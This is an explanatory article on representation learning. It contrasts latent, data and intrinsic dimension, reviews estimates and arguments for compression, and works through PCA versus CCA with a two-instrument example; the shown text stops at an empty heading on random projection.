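# Representation learning with fewer latent dimensions than data dimensions: why compression is assumed and what it costs

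## What it means for a representation to be smaller than its data

In machine learning, a representation is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from raw data, such as a photograph, a sentence or a sound recording. Other programs work with the list instead of the raw data. A search engine compares the list for a query with the lists for its documents. An image generator produces a list and turns it into a picture. Representation learning is the study of how to obtain such lists by training on examples, whereas engineers used to decide by hand what to measure. The list is usually much shorter than the raw data, and people commonly describe computing it as compression.

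A representation is smaller than its data when its latent dimension, d, is less than the data dimension, D. The data dimension is how many numbers describe one raw data point. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so D is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. The latent dimension is how many numbers the representation has, and a designer chooses it before training begins. These numbers are called latent, or hidden, because they don't appear in the raw data and the model has to compute them. Knowing that d is less than D is little guide to what the representation has lost, because a collection of images may vary in far fewer than 150,528 ways.

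### An image with ten numbers behind it

Computer-rendered scenes are convenient for studying this because their makers know exactly what varies. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DIdent, a set of such scenes. Each image is 224 by 224 pixels and shows a teapot above the ground, lit by a spotlight. Ten numbers determine the scene: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, two for the hues of the object and the ground, and two for the spotlight's hue and its position on a half-circle around the scene. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) added six more objects, including a hare and a dragon.

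The ten numbers are the factors of the image, and the rendering program is a function that turns them into 150,528 numbers. Theorists call such a function a mixing function. For ordinary photographs, nobody knows the factors or the mixing function, but the theory assumes that both exist. It also assumes that the mixing function is invertible, meaning that no two settings of the factors produce the same image. A plain ball would violate this assumption because it looks the same at every rotation.

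### Encoders, decoders and views

An encoder is a function from data to a representation, and a decoder is a function from the representation back to data. Both are normally neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters. In an autoencoder, the encoder f turns a data point x into f(x), and the decoder g turns f(x) into a reconstruction g(f(x)). Training adjusts both networks to bring the reconstruction close to x, often by reducing the average squared difference between them.

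The chapter *Autoencoders* in *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) points out that a perfect copy of the input has no use in itself. People want the representation in the middle, so they restrict the network to keep it from copying everything. The common restriction is to set the number of latent dimensions, d, below the number of data dimensions, D, which makes the autoencoder "undercomplete". An overcomplete autoencoder, where d is greater than D, could learn to pass its input straight through unless it is restricted in some other way. *A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion* (2018) notes that this risk already arises when d equals D.

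Many encoders train without a decoder, using multiple views of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph or an image and its caption. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give views of the same thing similar representations and views of different things dissimilar ones. Without the second requirement, an encoder could match every pair perfectly by mapping all inputs to the same point, but it would retain no information about them.

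Pairs of views divide the factors in two. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call the factors that stay the same across views *content* and those that may change *style*. The content size, n_c, is the number of content dimensions. In one experiment, they rendered a scene twice with different hues for the object, the ground and the spotlight. The other seven of the ten factors stayed fixed, so n_c was 7. In another, they also changed the positions of the object and the spotlight, which left only the three rotation factors fixed, so n_c fell to 3. Because the images had the same ten factors in both experiments, content size depends on how the pairs are made, and nobody can determine it from the images alone.

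The same holds when the paired views come from recordings of a physical system. In *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) used two consecutive frames from videos of a swinging pendulum as one view and the next two as the other. The earlier frames help predict the later ones because they show the pendulum's state of motion, which takes two numbers to describe, its angle and its speed. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, takes four. The researchers estimated both counts correctly from the raw pixels. The frames also show the shape of the pendulum's arm, but recording that shape is a different task from predicting the motion and calls for different variables.

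### Four quantities that "compression" runs together

A "compressed" representation may be one with a small latent dimension, d. The word can also refer to three other quantities, none of which has to change with d.

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) describes the intrinsic dimension of the data, m, as the smallest number of degrees of freedom that suffices to describe the data locally. The surface of a globe shows why the definition says "locally". A point on the surface has three coordinates in space, so D = 3, but latitude and longitude are enough to locate it on the surface, so m = 2. Principal component analysis would still give three dimensions, because it looks for one flat subspace that holds all the data, and no flat plane contains the globe.

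For the rendered images, m is 10. A small change to any of the ten factors moves the image in an independent direction through the space of 150,528 numbers, and there are no other independent directions. The choice among seven objects doesn't add to m, because switching objects jumps between separate ten-dimensional surfaces without adding a direction within any of them. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, checked that such a number can be estimated from pixels alone. They generated pictures of dogs by varying ten inputs of an image generator and holding the rest at zero, and the estimate settled at around ten. Estimates for photographs are also far below their pixel count.

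The effective dimension of a trained model's representation is the number of its d dimensions that it actually uses. If a representation has 1,000 numbers and 990 of them never change from one image to the next, its effective dimension is at most ten. The name is not standard. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) notes that the literature uses "effective dimension" in several disjoint senses, and uses it for the rate at which the number of small balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink.

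The last quantity is the rate, the number of bits the representation carries about the data. It takes k bits to pick out one of 2^k equally likely possibilities. If each of the 150,528 values in an image takes one of 256 levels, which is eight bits, the uncompressed image occupies 1,204,224 bits. Identifying which of the seven objects appears in it takes less than three bits. Sorting the images by object depends on those bits, even though they add no dimensions.

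| Quantity | Symbol | What fixes it | In the rendered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data dimension | D | the format of the raw data | 150,528 |
| Latent dimension | d | the designer | free to choose |
| Intrinsic dimension | m | the data | 10 |
| Content size | n_c | how the views are made | 7 if only hues change, 3 if positions change too |
| Effective dimension | none | the trained model | at most d |
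| Rate | none | the trained model and its numerical precision | at most the bits in the image |

Papers use these letters differently. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write d for the data dimension and n for the number of factors, while Pope and colleagues write d for the intrinsic dimension.

### How the four come apart

A code can have fewer dimensions than its data without having fewer bits. The 1,204,224 bits of an image, written one after another behind a binary point, form a single number between 0 and 1. An encoder that output this number would have d = 1, and a decoder that read the digits back would recover every pixel. The definition of dimension allows this, but computers store each number to a limited precision, commonly 16 or 32 bits. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a version that needs far fewer bits, though they say it does not happen in practice. A very powerful encoder gives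 each training image a serial number, and the decoder looks the image up. Twenty bits would be enough for a million images. The example shows that a one-number code can reproduce its training data perfectly without extracting anything useful about it.

A representation can also have many dimensions and carry little information. An encoder that outputs a vector of 1,000 zeros for every image has d = 1,000 and a rate of zero. One that outputs 1,000 ones when the object is a hare and 1,000 zeros otherwise carries at most one bit per image.

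Less artificial cases sit between these extremes. Gulati and colleagues ran a controlled test in which they knew every quantity in advance. They drew four hidden numbers for each of two views, correlated the two sets, and passed each set through a fixed nonlinear network that turned four numbers into 500. Then they trained a pair of encoders on the views with a contrastive objective, giving each encoder 64 outputs. So D was 500, d was 64 and m was 4. Given about a thousand samples, the effective dimension of the trained encoders also came out at four. The two views shared only 2 bits of information, half a bit for each hidden number, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between a number and its partner in the other view. (Two bits is what the views have in common. Either representation may carry much more about its own view.)

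Adding noise to the 500 observed numbers reduced the shared information, but the number of dimensions the views shared stayed at four. Standard estimates of intrinsic dimension became misleading under the same noise, drifting towards 500. In a strict sense 500 is correct, since data with independent noise in every coordinate does vary in 500 ways, but 496 of those ways don't help predict one view from the other.

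Even m can be hard to estimate from real measurements. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, trained an autoencoder on 301,539 outlines of inkjet droplets, each a list of 320 numbers. With five latent dimensions available, the model used between one and two. Three methods of estimating the outlines' intrinsic dimension gave values from 1.9 to nearly 12. The spread seems to come from scale, since the outlines lie close to a surface of about two dimensions at coarse resolution but differ in further ways at finer resolution. Hashemi and colleagues note that intrinsic dimension is a property of the data and that their model's use of two dimensions does not make the data two-dimensional. The model had discarded some information. Going from two latent dimensions to five cut the reconstruction error by a factor of about 1.7, but made no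 measurable difference to any of the three tasks the representation was meant for, such as predicting a droplet's outline from the printer's settings.

The dimensions reported for handwritten digits also vary. Each image in MNIST, the standard collection, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so D = 784. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) gathers earlier results: estimates of m between 7 and 13, an autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions that needed fewer than ten of them, and another that reconstructed the digits accurately with d = 5. Either m is lower than most of the estimates, or the reconstructions counted as accurate despite some loss. Reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

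### Encoders of 3, 10 and 1,000 dimensions

Suppose three encoders are trained on the rendered images, with d = 3, d = 10 and d = 1,000. All three representations are much smaller than the data, since even the largest d is less than one per cent of D. Compared with the ten factors, however, the first has too few dimensions to give each factor its own, the second has exactly enough, and the third has a hundred times as many.

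The three-dimensional encoder outputs fewer numbers than the data has factors. If its training pairs share only the object's rotation, three numbers may be just enough to represent the content. If the pairs differ only in hue, seven shared factors have to fit into three numbers, and it is not obvious whether the encoder would keep three of them or some blend of all seven.

At ten dimensions, the count matches m, but that may not be enough, because rotation angles wrap around (359 degrees is next to 1 degree) and an ordinary number line does not.

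The encoder with 1,000 dimensions has 990 more dimensions than there are factors. Training might leave the extra dimensions unused, or it might use them to encode style that the designer wanted to discard. The outcome could differ between an autoencoder and a contrastive encoder of the same size.

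## Why the latent dimension is usually assumed to be smaller

Designers nearly always make d smaller than D, although the definition of a representation does not require it. They give several reasons: real data has few intrinsic dimensions, learning in many dimensions would take an impossible number of examples, a wide autoencoder would copy its input, long vectors take more memory and computation, and the mathematics is easier. The second reason depends on the first, which is a claim about the data. Even if that claim is true, it does not by itself determine how many outputs an encoder should have.

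### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold of dimension m is a set that looks like ordinary m-dimensional space up close, as the Earth's surface looks flat from the ground. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) describes the hypothesis as the idea that "data tend to lie near a low dimensional manifold", meaning that m is much smaller than D. This is true of the rendered teapots because a program with ten inputs drew them, but it is an empirical claim about photographs.

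One common argument for assuming a smaller latent dimension, which Pope and colleagues repeat, is that randomly chosen pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture, so real images must occupy a minute part of pixel space. That is true, but it shows little about dimension. A cube whose sides are nine tenths of the full range fills about 10^−6,888 of the volume of a space with 150,528 dimensions, yet the cube still has all 150,528 of them. Another argument is that every image has close neighbours, which can be reached by smoothly changing properties such as contrast or brightness. This shows that images vary in some directions but not how many, so the dimension has to be measured.

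Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension by maximum likelihood from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Their estimates ranged from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with D = 150,528, depending on how many neighbours they counted. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports about 45 for photographs of the same size, using the TwoNN estimator, which uses only the two nearest neighbours.

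The agreement offers limited reassurance, because the two estimators are closely related and share a bias. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) tests both on manifolds of known dimension and finds that they underestimate it, by more as the true dimension grows. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) tests two other neighbour-based methods on synthetic data with 900 intrinsic dimensions in a space of 1,024. They missed by 825 and 891 on average, giving estimates of roughly 75 and 9. Pope and colleagues checked their estimator on dog images generated from ten numbers, but the bias is still small at ten dimensions.

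Newer methods estimate the dimension with diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from data. Close to the manifold, the model's corrections point straight back towards it, so the directions without corrections are those along the manifold. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) reports estimates of 11 and 51 for spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space.

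On real images, such methods give much higher estimates than those of Pope and colleagues. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, where D = 784 and neighbour-based estimates run from 7 to 13, *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) estimates about 130. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. The older methods also disagree with each other. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight of them to images of the digit 1 and got estimates from 7.9 to 84.7. On 698 pictures of a sculpted face that vary only in camera position (two numbers) and lighting (one), the same eight gave estimates from 3.5 to 25.7.

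A higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Kamkari and colleagues found that their results on images depend strongly on the diffusion model's architecture. Osada tested their method on curved data with at most 200 intrinsic dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space. Its estimates were off by 1,241 on average, compared with about 5 for Osada's own method.

Plausible values of m for MNIST therefore range from about 7 to 150, and the estimate of 43 for ImageNet is probably too low, perhaps by a lot. All of these figures are still well below D. For images, m does seem to be smaller than D, but nobody has measured m accurately enough to use it to choose d.

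### One manifold or many

The hypothesis in its simplest form also implies that m is the same everywhere, but there is good evidence against this. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. For example, a handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a 1, and gradually changing a 2 into an 8 produces shapes that are neither digit.

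Brown and colleagues tested whether the data comes in separate pieces by using image generators that turn random noise into pictures. If such a generator is continuous and its noise comes from one connected region, its pictures form one connected set, so it cannot match data that comes in pieces. They compared one generator for a whole dataset with a set of generators, one per class, using the same amount of computation. On MNIST, the separate generators produced more realistic images, scoring 13.5 against 19.1 on FID, a measure where lower is better. Splitting the digits at random gave a worse score of 23.7, so the gain did not come merely from having more networks. On CIFAR-100, however, which has 100 classes, the split by class did much worse than a single generator, perhaps because each class has too few images. On photographs of house numbers, a random split did about as well as a split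 by class.

Brown and colleagues also estimated m for each class and found a wide spread in every dataset except the house numbers. This evidence is weaker because it relies on the same estimator that Pope and colleagues used, and the estimator's bias may not cancel when classes are compared. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the layers of ordinary neural networks cannot increase the intrinsic dimension of the data passing through them, yet the estimates routinely rise in the early layers, so even their ordering is wrong there.

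Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found that local dimension varies significantly with image content, which is consistent with Brown and colleagues. Wang and Wang (2024) go further in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, arguing that local dimension changes from point to point even within one connected piece. If so, a union of separate manifolds is also too simple a model.

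Language models begin by turning each token, a word or a piece of a word, into a vector. To test whether these vectors lie on a manifold, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r of each token. On a manifold of dimension m, the count grows roughly as r^m, so a plot of log count against log r is a straight line with slope m. A statistically significant bend in the line is evidence against a manifold. They found such bends at 68 of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 and at 33 to 54 tokens in each of three other models.

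About one token in a thousand failed the test, but a single genuine exception is enough to refute a claim about the whole set, and passing doesn't prove that the other tokens lie on a manifold. However, the test assumes a limit on curvature, so a very tightly curved manifold could fail it. It also examines vectors that the models learned, not raw data.

For the model Mistral 7B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the slopes also gave a median local dimension of 48 at short distances and 6 at longer ones. For Llemma 7B, the median was the full 4,096 at short distances and 11 at longer ones. So data can fail to be a manifold and still have a low dimension in most places, and whether the dimension is low can depend on the scale at which it is measured.

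A designer may therefore have no single m to match, because a latent dimension large enough for the most complicated images will be larger than necessary for the simple ones.

### How much data learning takes

The argument from sample size begins with a prediction problem. Suppose each data point consists of D numbers and comes with a noisy measurement of some quantity y, and nearby points have similar values of y. One can predict y at a new point by averaging the measurements of all the data points within a distance h of it.

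This average has two sources of error. Examples at a distance h may differ from the target by an amount proportional to h, which adds about h² to the squared error. Noise adds an amount inversely proportional to the number of examples averaged. If n examples fill the space evenly, about n·h^D of them lie within distance h, so the noise adds about 1/(n·h^D). A smaller h reduces the first error but increases the second. The total is smallest when the two are about equal, which gives h ≈ n^(−1/(2+D)) and a total error of about n^(−2/(2+D)). By a standard result in statistics, no method can improve on this rate for all functions of this kind.

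Halving the error requires k times as much data, where k^(−2/(2+D)) = 1/2, so k = 2^((2+D)/2). At D = 100, k is 2^51, or more than two quadrillion.

If the data lie on a manifold of dimension m, the number of examples within a distance h of a point on it is about n·h^m. Similarly, the number of towns within a given distance of a point on the globe grows with the square of the distance rather than the cube, because the globe's surface is two-dimensional. With m in place of D, the calculation gives an error that shrinks as n^(−2/(2+m)). At m = 5, halving the error takes 2^3.5, or about 11, times as much data.

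The averaging method measured distances between raw data points, using all D numbers, and never computed a representation. It benefited from the data's low intrinsic dimension without needing an estimate of it. The argument therefore requires low-dimensional data but not a narrow representation.

Experiments with neural networks support this. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish generated images of two dog breeds. At a fixed image size, raising the intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128 increased the number of examples needed to reach the same accuracy. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels across, with the intrinsic dimension fixed at 128, hardly changed that number. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) reports a similar result for diffusion models, which produced substantially better images when the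 training images had 10 intrinsic dimensions than when they had 100. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) relies on the low intrinsic dimension of images in a generator that has no compressed latent.

How much the argument explains is another matter. Brown and colleagues call a low intrinsic dimension the most plausible explanation for the success of machine learning on such data. But the formula is unforgiving well below 150,528 dimensions:

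| Intrinsic dimension | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11 times |
| 10 | 64 times |
| 26 (lowest ImageNet estimate) | 16,384 times |
| 43 (highest ImageNet estimate) | 5.9 million times |
| 130 (a diffusion-based MNIST estimate) | 7 × 10^19 times |

If m for ImageNet is 43 or more, a low intrinsic dimension cannot be the whole explanation. The rate is a worst case over all functions without abrupt changes, and the functions people want to learn presumably have much more structure.

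A shorter representation needs fewer labelled examples in one common situation, when someone fits a simple predictor on top of it. A linear predictor has one weight for each latent dimension, and fitting d weights by least squares to n noisy examples adds an error of about σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. For the same added error, d = 1,000 therefore requires a hundred times as many labelled examples as d = 10, provided that ten numbers hold everything the task requires. An alternative is to keep the 1,000 dimensions and penalise large weights.

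### Stopping an autoencoder from copying

An autoencoder with d equal to D can simply copy its input, as the linear case shows most clearly. If the encoder multiplies the input by an invertible matrix W and the decoder multiplies the result by W^−1, the output equals the input for every input, even random noise. Every invertible W therefore gives zero reconstruction error, so minimizing this error does not favor a W that makes the useful information easy to read.

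When the latent dimension d is smaller than the data dimension D, a linear autoencoder cannot copy every input. It can reconstruct the training data well only by being less accurate on other inputs, and this requires it to learn some regularity in the training data. A narrow layer does not guarantee that an autoencoder learns such regularities, however, because a flexible nonlinear encoder can assign each training example a serial number, which the decoder then uses to look up the example.

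A narrow layer is not necessary either. A denoising autoencoder receives an input with added noise and has to produce the clean original. If the noise has variance σ² in each of the D numbers, an autoencoder that copies its input keeps all the noise and has an average squared error of Dσ². If the data lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace, an autoencoder that projects its input onto that subspace removes the noise in all other directions, which reduces the error to mσ². With D = 150,528 and m = 10, copying has about 15,000 times the error of projection. Neither error depends on the latent dimension, so training favours projection whether the middle layer is narrow or wide.

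A masked autoencoder has to fill in hidden parts of its input. Copying the visible parts doesn't help, because the hidden parts can only be predicted from how the parts of an image usually go together. Masked autoencoders for images commonly cut a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 768 numbers each, and a widely used large version describes each patch with 1,024 numbers. A 224 by 224 picture has 196 patches, so its representation has 200,704 numbers, a third more than the picture. People still turn these encoders into accurate image classifiers with a little further training.

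Sparse autoencoders restrict the number of latent dimensions used for each input rather than the total. Only a few can be non-zero for any one input, but there may be many more of them than data dimensions. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break the internal activity of language models into features that a person can name. If 20 out of 10,000 latent dimensions may be active at a time, inputs that share the same active 20 have codes on one flat, 20-dimensional piece of the latent space, and other inputs have codes on other pieces. This is quite close to the union of manifolds that Brown and colleagues describe, and it suits data whose dimension varies from place to place.

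### Storage and computing cost

Some reasons for small representations are unrelated to learning. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) observes that practical considerations, such as limits on system memory, often determine the number of dimensions.

A smaller representation needs much less storage and computation. At 32 bits per number, a representation with d = 512 takes 2,048 bytes, so a million images take about 2 gigabytes. With d = 150,528 they would take about 600 gigabytes, four times as much as the uncompressed images, whose values need only eight bits each. Comparing a query with all million images by dot product takes 512 million multiplications with the smaller representation and about 150 billion with the larger one.

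However, memory depends on the number of bits, and using fewer dimensions is only one way to reduce it. A representation with 2,048 numbers of eight bits each takes up the same 2,048 bytes as one with 512 numbers of 32 bits. The sparse code with 20 active dimensions out of 10,000 is smaller than either. Each active dimension needs 14 bits for its index and 32 bits for its value, so the whole code fits in 115 bytes. Computing time is harder to reduce without lowering d. When most entries are non-zero, the number of multiplications grows in proportion to d, although lower precision can make each one faster.

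### Convenience in proofs

Theorists who ask whether training can recover the factors behind the data usually assume that an invertible mixing function maps a few factors to many observed numbers. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also assume that this function is smooth and that the n factors range over an open, simply connected region of n-dimensional space. They point out that the data must then form an n-dimensional manifold inside the much larger data space. The manifold hypothesis follows from the assumptions of these proofs, so the proofs are not evidence for it.

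Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, call this a common assumption in the field. It is attractive because if two scenes could produce the same photograph, no encoder could tell which one had produced it. But the assumption does not fully match real images. A connected region has the same dimension throughout, so the assumption excludes the unions of manifolds of different dimensions for which Brown and colleagues found evidence. Invertibility also fails whenever one object completely hides another.

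The assumption is about the number of factors, n, not the latent dimension, d, and it doesn't require n to be smaller than the data dimension, D. Independent component analysis, the classical method for separating mixed voices, typically assumes as many voices as microphones. The encoder also doesn't need exactly as many outputs as there are factors. Shrestha and Fu prove that, under their conditions, content and style can still be recovered when the designer allows too many dimensions for both, as long as training also keeps the style part as sparse as possible.

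### Useful models that keep every dimension

In 2018 Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon built i-RevNet, an image classifier that throws away nothing until its last step, although many researchers had long thought that such classifiers work by gradually throwing away whatever is irrelevant to the class. Its layers split their input into two halves, a and b, leave a as it is, and replace b with b + F(a), where F is any neural network. Computing F(a) again and subtracting it undoes the step, so F itself need not be invertible. The output has as many numbers as the input.

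A stack of such layers, with the halves changing roles, can transform an image substantially while keeping d equal to D. Trained on ImageNet, i-RevNet came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks, and running it backwards from its last hidden layer recovers the original image. Only the final step, which turns that layer into scores for the 1,000 classes, loses information. The earlier layers rearrange the information so that a simple rule can identify the class. The example shows that a good classifier can keep all the information until the final step, though it doesn't show that discarding information is useless.

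Normalizing flows apply the same device to modelling probabilities. A flow is an invertible function f that turns data into simple random noise, and it gives the probability density of a data point as

log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The last term measures how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. Only a square matrix has a determinant, so in a standard flow d has to equal D.

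Keeping all D dimensions does cause a problem for flows. The noise spreads in all D directions, and a smooth invertible function cannot flatten it onto a manifold with fewer dimensions. Brown and colleagues note that maximum likelihood training can then fail to learn the distribution even from unlimited data. The model can raise its likelihood indefinitely by concentrating density near the manifold, and the likelihood then depends little on whether the density along the manifold is correct. Diffusion models can also work with all D numbers throughout, yet Kamkari and colleagues point out that they don't have this difficulty with low-dimensional data. The problem with flows therefore seems to come from combining full dimension with strict invertibility, rather than from full dimension alone.

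### Which reasons call for fewer dimensions

| Reason | What it requires | Alternatives to a smaller d |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold hypothesis | nothing of the encoder; it makes a small d possible | none needed |
| Sample size, in general | data with a small m | none needed |
| Sample size, for a linear predictor on top | few weights, or small ones | a penalty on large weights |
| Copying | a task that copying cannot solve | noise, masking, sparsity |
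| Storage | few bits | lower precision, sparsity |
| Computing with dense vectors | few numbers | lower precision, in part |
| Proofs | no more factors than data dimensions | none needed |

Reducing the computation that dense vectors require is the only one of these reasons that specifically calls for fewer dimensions. It is a good reason, and may be decisive for a search engine with billions of documents, but it doesn't determine which information a representation should contain. A smaller d is one of several remedies for copying and for predictors with too many weights.

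None of these reasons gives a value for d either. The intrinsic dimension is the natural candidate, but it is uncertain by a factor of ten even for handwritten digits and probably differs from one image to the next. It also counts every way the data can vary. For the pairs of rendered scenes that differ only in hue, m is 10 and the content size is 7, so an encoder with d = m has three more dimensions than are needed to represent the content.

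## What linear compression loses and what it can keep

An encoder is linear when each latent number is a weighted sum of the D data numbers. Linear encoders are too simple for most work with photographs, but we can calculate exactly what they lose. That loss depends on what the designer wants to keep and how the decoder uses the latent numbers.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard linear method. It subtracts the average from the data and computes the covariance matrix Σ, a D × D table in which the entry for row i and column j is the average product of coordinates i and j. The eigenvectors of Σ are D perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along its direction. PCA keeps each data point's coordinates along the d directions with the largest variance and drops the rest.

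The reconstruction x̂ misses exactly the dropped coordinates, so its average squared error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues:

E‖x − x̂‖² = λ_(d+1) + … + λ_D.

If the eigenvalues are 50, 30, 15 and 5, keeping the first two eigenvectors loses 20 of the 100 units of variance. By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, no linear encoder and decoder with d latent dimensions can have a lower error than projecting onto the first d eigenvectors. This is because the error of a projection is the total variance minus the variance inside the subspace, and no d perpendicular directions hold more variance than those eigenvectors.

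A linear autoencoder trained to minimise squared error therefore cannot beat PCA. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum of this error is also a global minimum. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle, where the network uses the wrong eigenvectors and can reduce its error by rotating towards one with a larger eigenvalue. The trained network finds the same subspace as PCA but not necessarily the same coordinates, because the decoder can undo any invertible linear mixing of the code. Each latent dimension may therefore be a linear combination of all d components.

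### Variance is not importance

Squared error treats a signal as important in proportion to its variance. Suppose that two instruments record the same event. Both pick up a shared signal c with variance 1. The first also picks up a private signal u from its surroundings, and the second a private signal v, each with variance 100. The three signals are independent and have mean zero, and each instrument outputs two numbers:

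- view 1: (c + u)/√2 and (c − u)/√2
- view 2: (c + v)/√2 and (c − v)/√2

Here c is the content, with n_c = 1, and u and v are style. The covariance matrix of view 1 has an eigenvalue of 100 along u and 1 along c. One-dimensional PCA keeps u, which accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99%, and its code contains nothing about c. PCA on view 2 keeps v, so the two codes have nothing in common.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) uses both views at once. Harold Hotelling introduced it in 1936 to find what schoolchildren's reading scores and arithmetic scores had in common. It chooses weights a for view 1 and b for view 2 that make the two weighted sums as correlated as possible:

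ρ = aᵀΣ₁₂b / √(aᵀΣ₁₁a · bᵀΣ₂₂b),

where Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ are the covariance matrices of the two views and Σ₁₂ holds the covariances between them. Further pairs of weights maximise the same ratio, with the condition that their sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In the example, adding the two numbers in either view gives √2·c, so the first pair has a correlation of 1 and the code is the shared signal.

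| Reduction to one dimension | Code for view 1 | Variance of view 1 kept | Correlation between the two codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on each view | u | 99% | 0 |
| CCA on both views | c | 1% | 1 |

Comparing one number from each instrument at a time would not reveal c, because any number from view 1 has a correlation of only 0.01 with any number from view 2. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives this as the reason for treating each view as a whole.

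The strength of the private signals doesn't affect the correlations CCA finds, because CCA is equivalent to rescaling each view until it has variance 1 in every direction and then finding the directions along which the rescaled views vary together most. Making u a thousand times stronger gives it an even larger share of the variance but doesn't change these correlations. Measurement noise does change them. Independent noise of variance 1 in each of the four numbers doubles the variance in the direction of c without adding to the covariance, which halves the correlation to 0.5.

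Karakasis and Saad present a theorem by Ibrahim and Sidiropoulos that covers any number of signals. In the theorem, each view is a noiseless linear mixture of n_c shared signals and some private ones. If all the signals are linearly independent and each view has at least as many measurements as signals, CCA with d = n_c recovers exactly the space that the shared signals span. This holds however small the shared signals' variance is.

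For linear mixtures, the number of latent dimensions needed to recover the content depends on the method. CCA needs n_c, while PCA needs enough for the content and every private signal with more variance than the content, which means two in the example. If d is larger than n_c, CCA's extra dimensions hold private signals, but their low correlations distinguish them from the content.

### Separate and joint reduction with limited data

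The theorem assumes noiseless data and enough samples. In *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction*, Abdelaleem, Roman and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without either. They generated pairs of views, each with 1,000 measurements, from one shared signal, private signals and noise. They compared PCA and CCA with two other joint methods, partial least squares (PLS) and regularised CCA. PLS maximises the covariance between the two codes instead of their correlation. Regularised CCA stabilises the covariance matrices so it still works with fewer samples than measurements, where ordinary CCA breaks down. A score of 1 meant perfect recovery of the shared signal and 0 meant none.

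With one private signal per view and one latent dimension, PCA failed whenever the private signal was stronger than the shared one, and increasing the number of samples from 300 to 3,000 did not help. PLS and regularised CCA were nearly perfect at both sample sizes. Adding a second latent dimension made PCA work.

With 30 private signals and one latent dimension, PCA failed to recover the shared signal even when the private signals were only about as strong. With 30 dimensions, it still missed the shared signal when that signal was weakest. With 31, enough for every signal, it recovered the shared signal at all strengths, although its score stayed well below 1. Regularised CCA recovered the shared signal almost perfectly with one dimension.

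PLS also got worse with 30 private signals, which surprised Abdelaleem and colleagues. The two-instrument example suggests a reason. In a sample of 1,000, the measured covariance between the unrelated signals u and v is typically about 100/√1,000, or 3. This is larger than the true covariance of 1 due to c, so PLS would often select u and v by mistake. CCA would avoid this mistake because the measured correlation between u and v is only about 0.03.

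Adding latent dimensions did not always help, even for the joint methods. Each added dimension is another direction to estimate from the same number of samples, and chance correlations build up. Regularised CCA did best when d was close to the number of shared signals, and PCA did best when d was close to the total number of shared and private signals.

Abdelaleem and colleagues repeated the comparison on handwritten digits. One view was a rotated and rescaled digit, and the other was a different image of the same digit with a cloudy background. Regularised CCA again found the shared signal with fewer dimensions than PCA. However, the score was the correlation between the two codes on new images, and CCA maximises this correlation on its training data. A test of how well the codes identify the digit would have been more neutral.

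Reducing each dataset with PCA before applying CCA is common, and *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, mentions it as a possible first step. In the two-instrument example, using PCA to reduce each view to one dimension would remove c, and CCA could not recover it. Many nonlinear objectives also favour high variance.

### Random projection and distances

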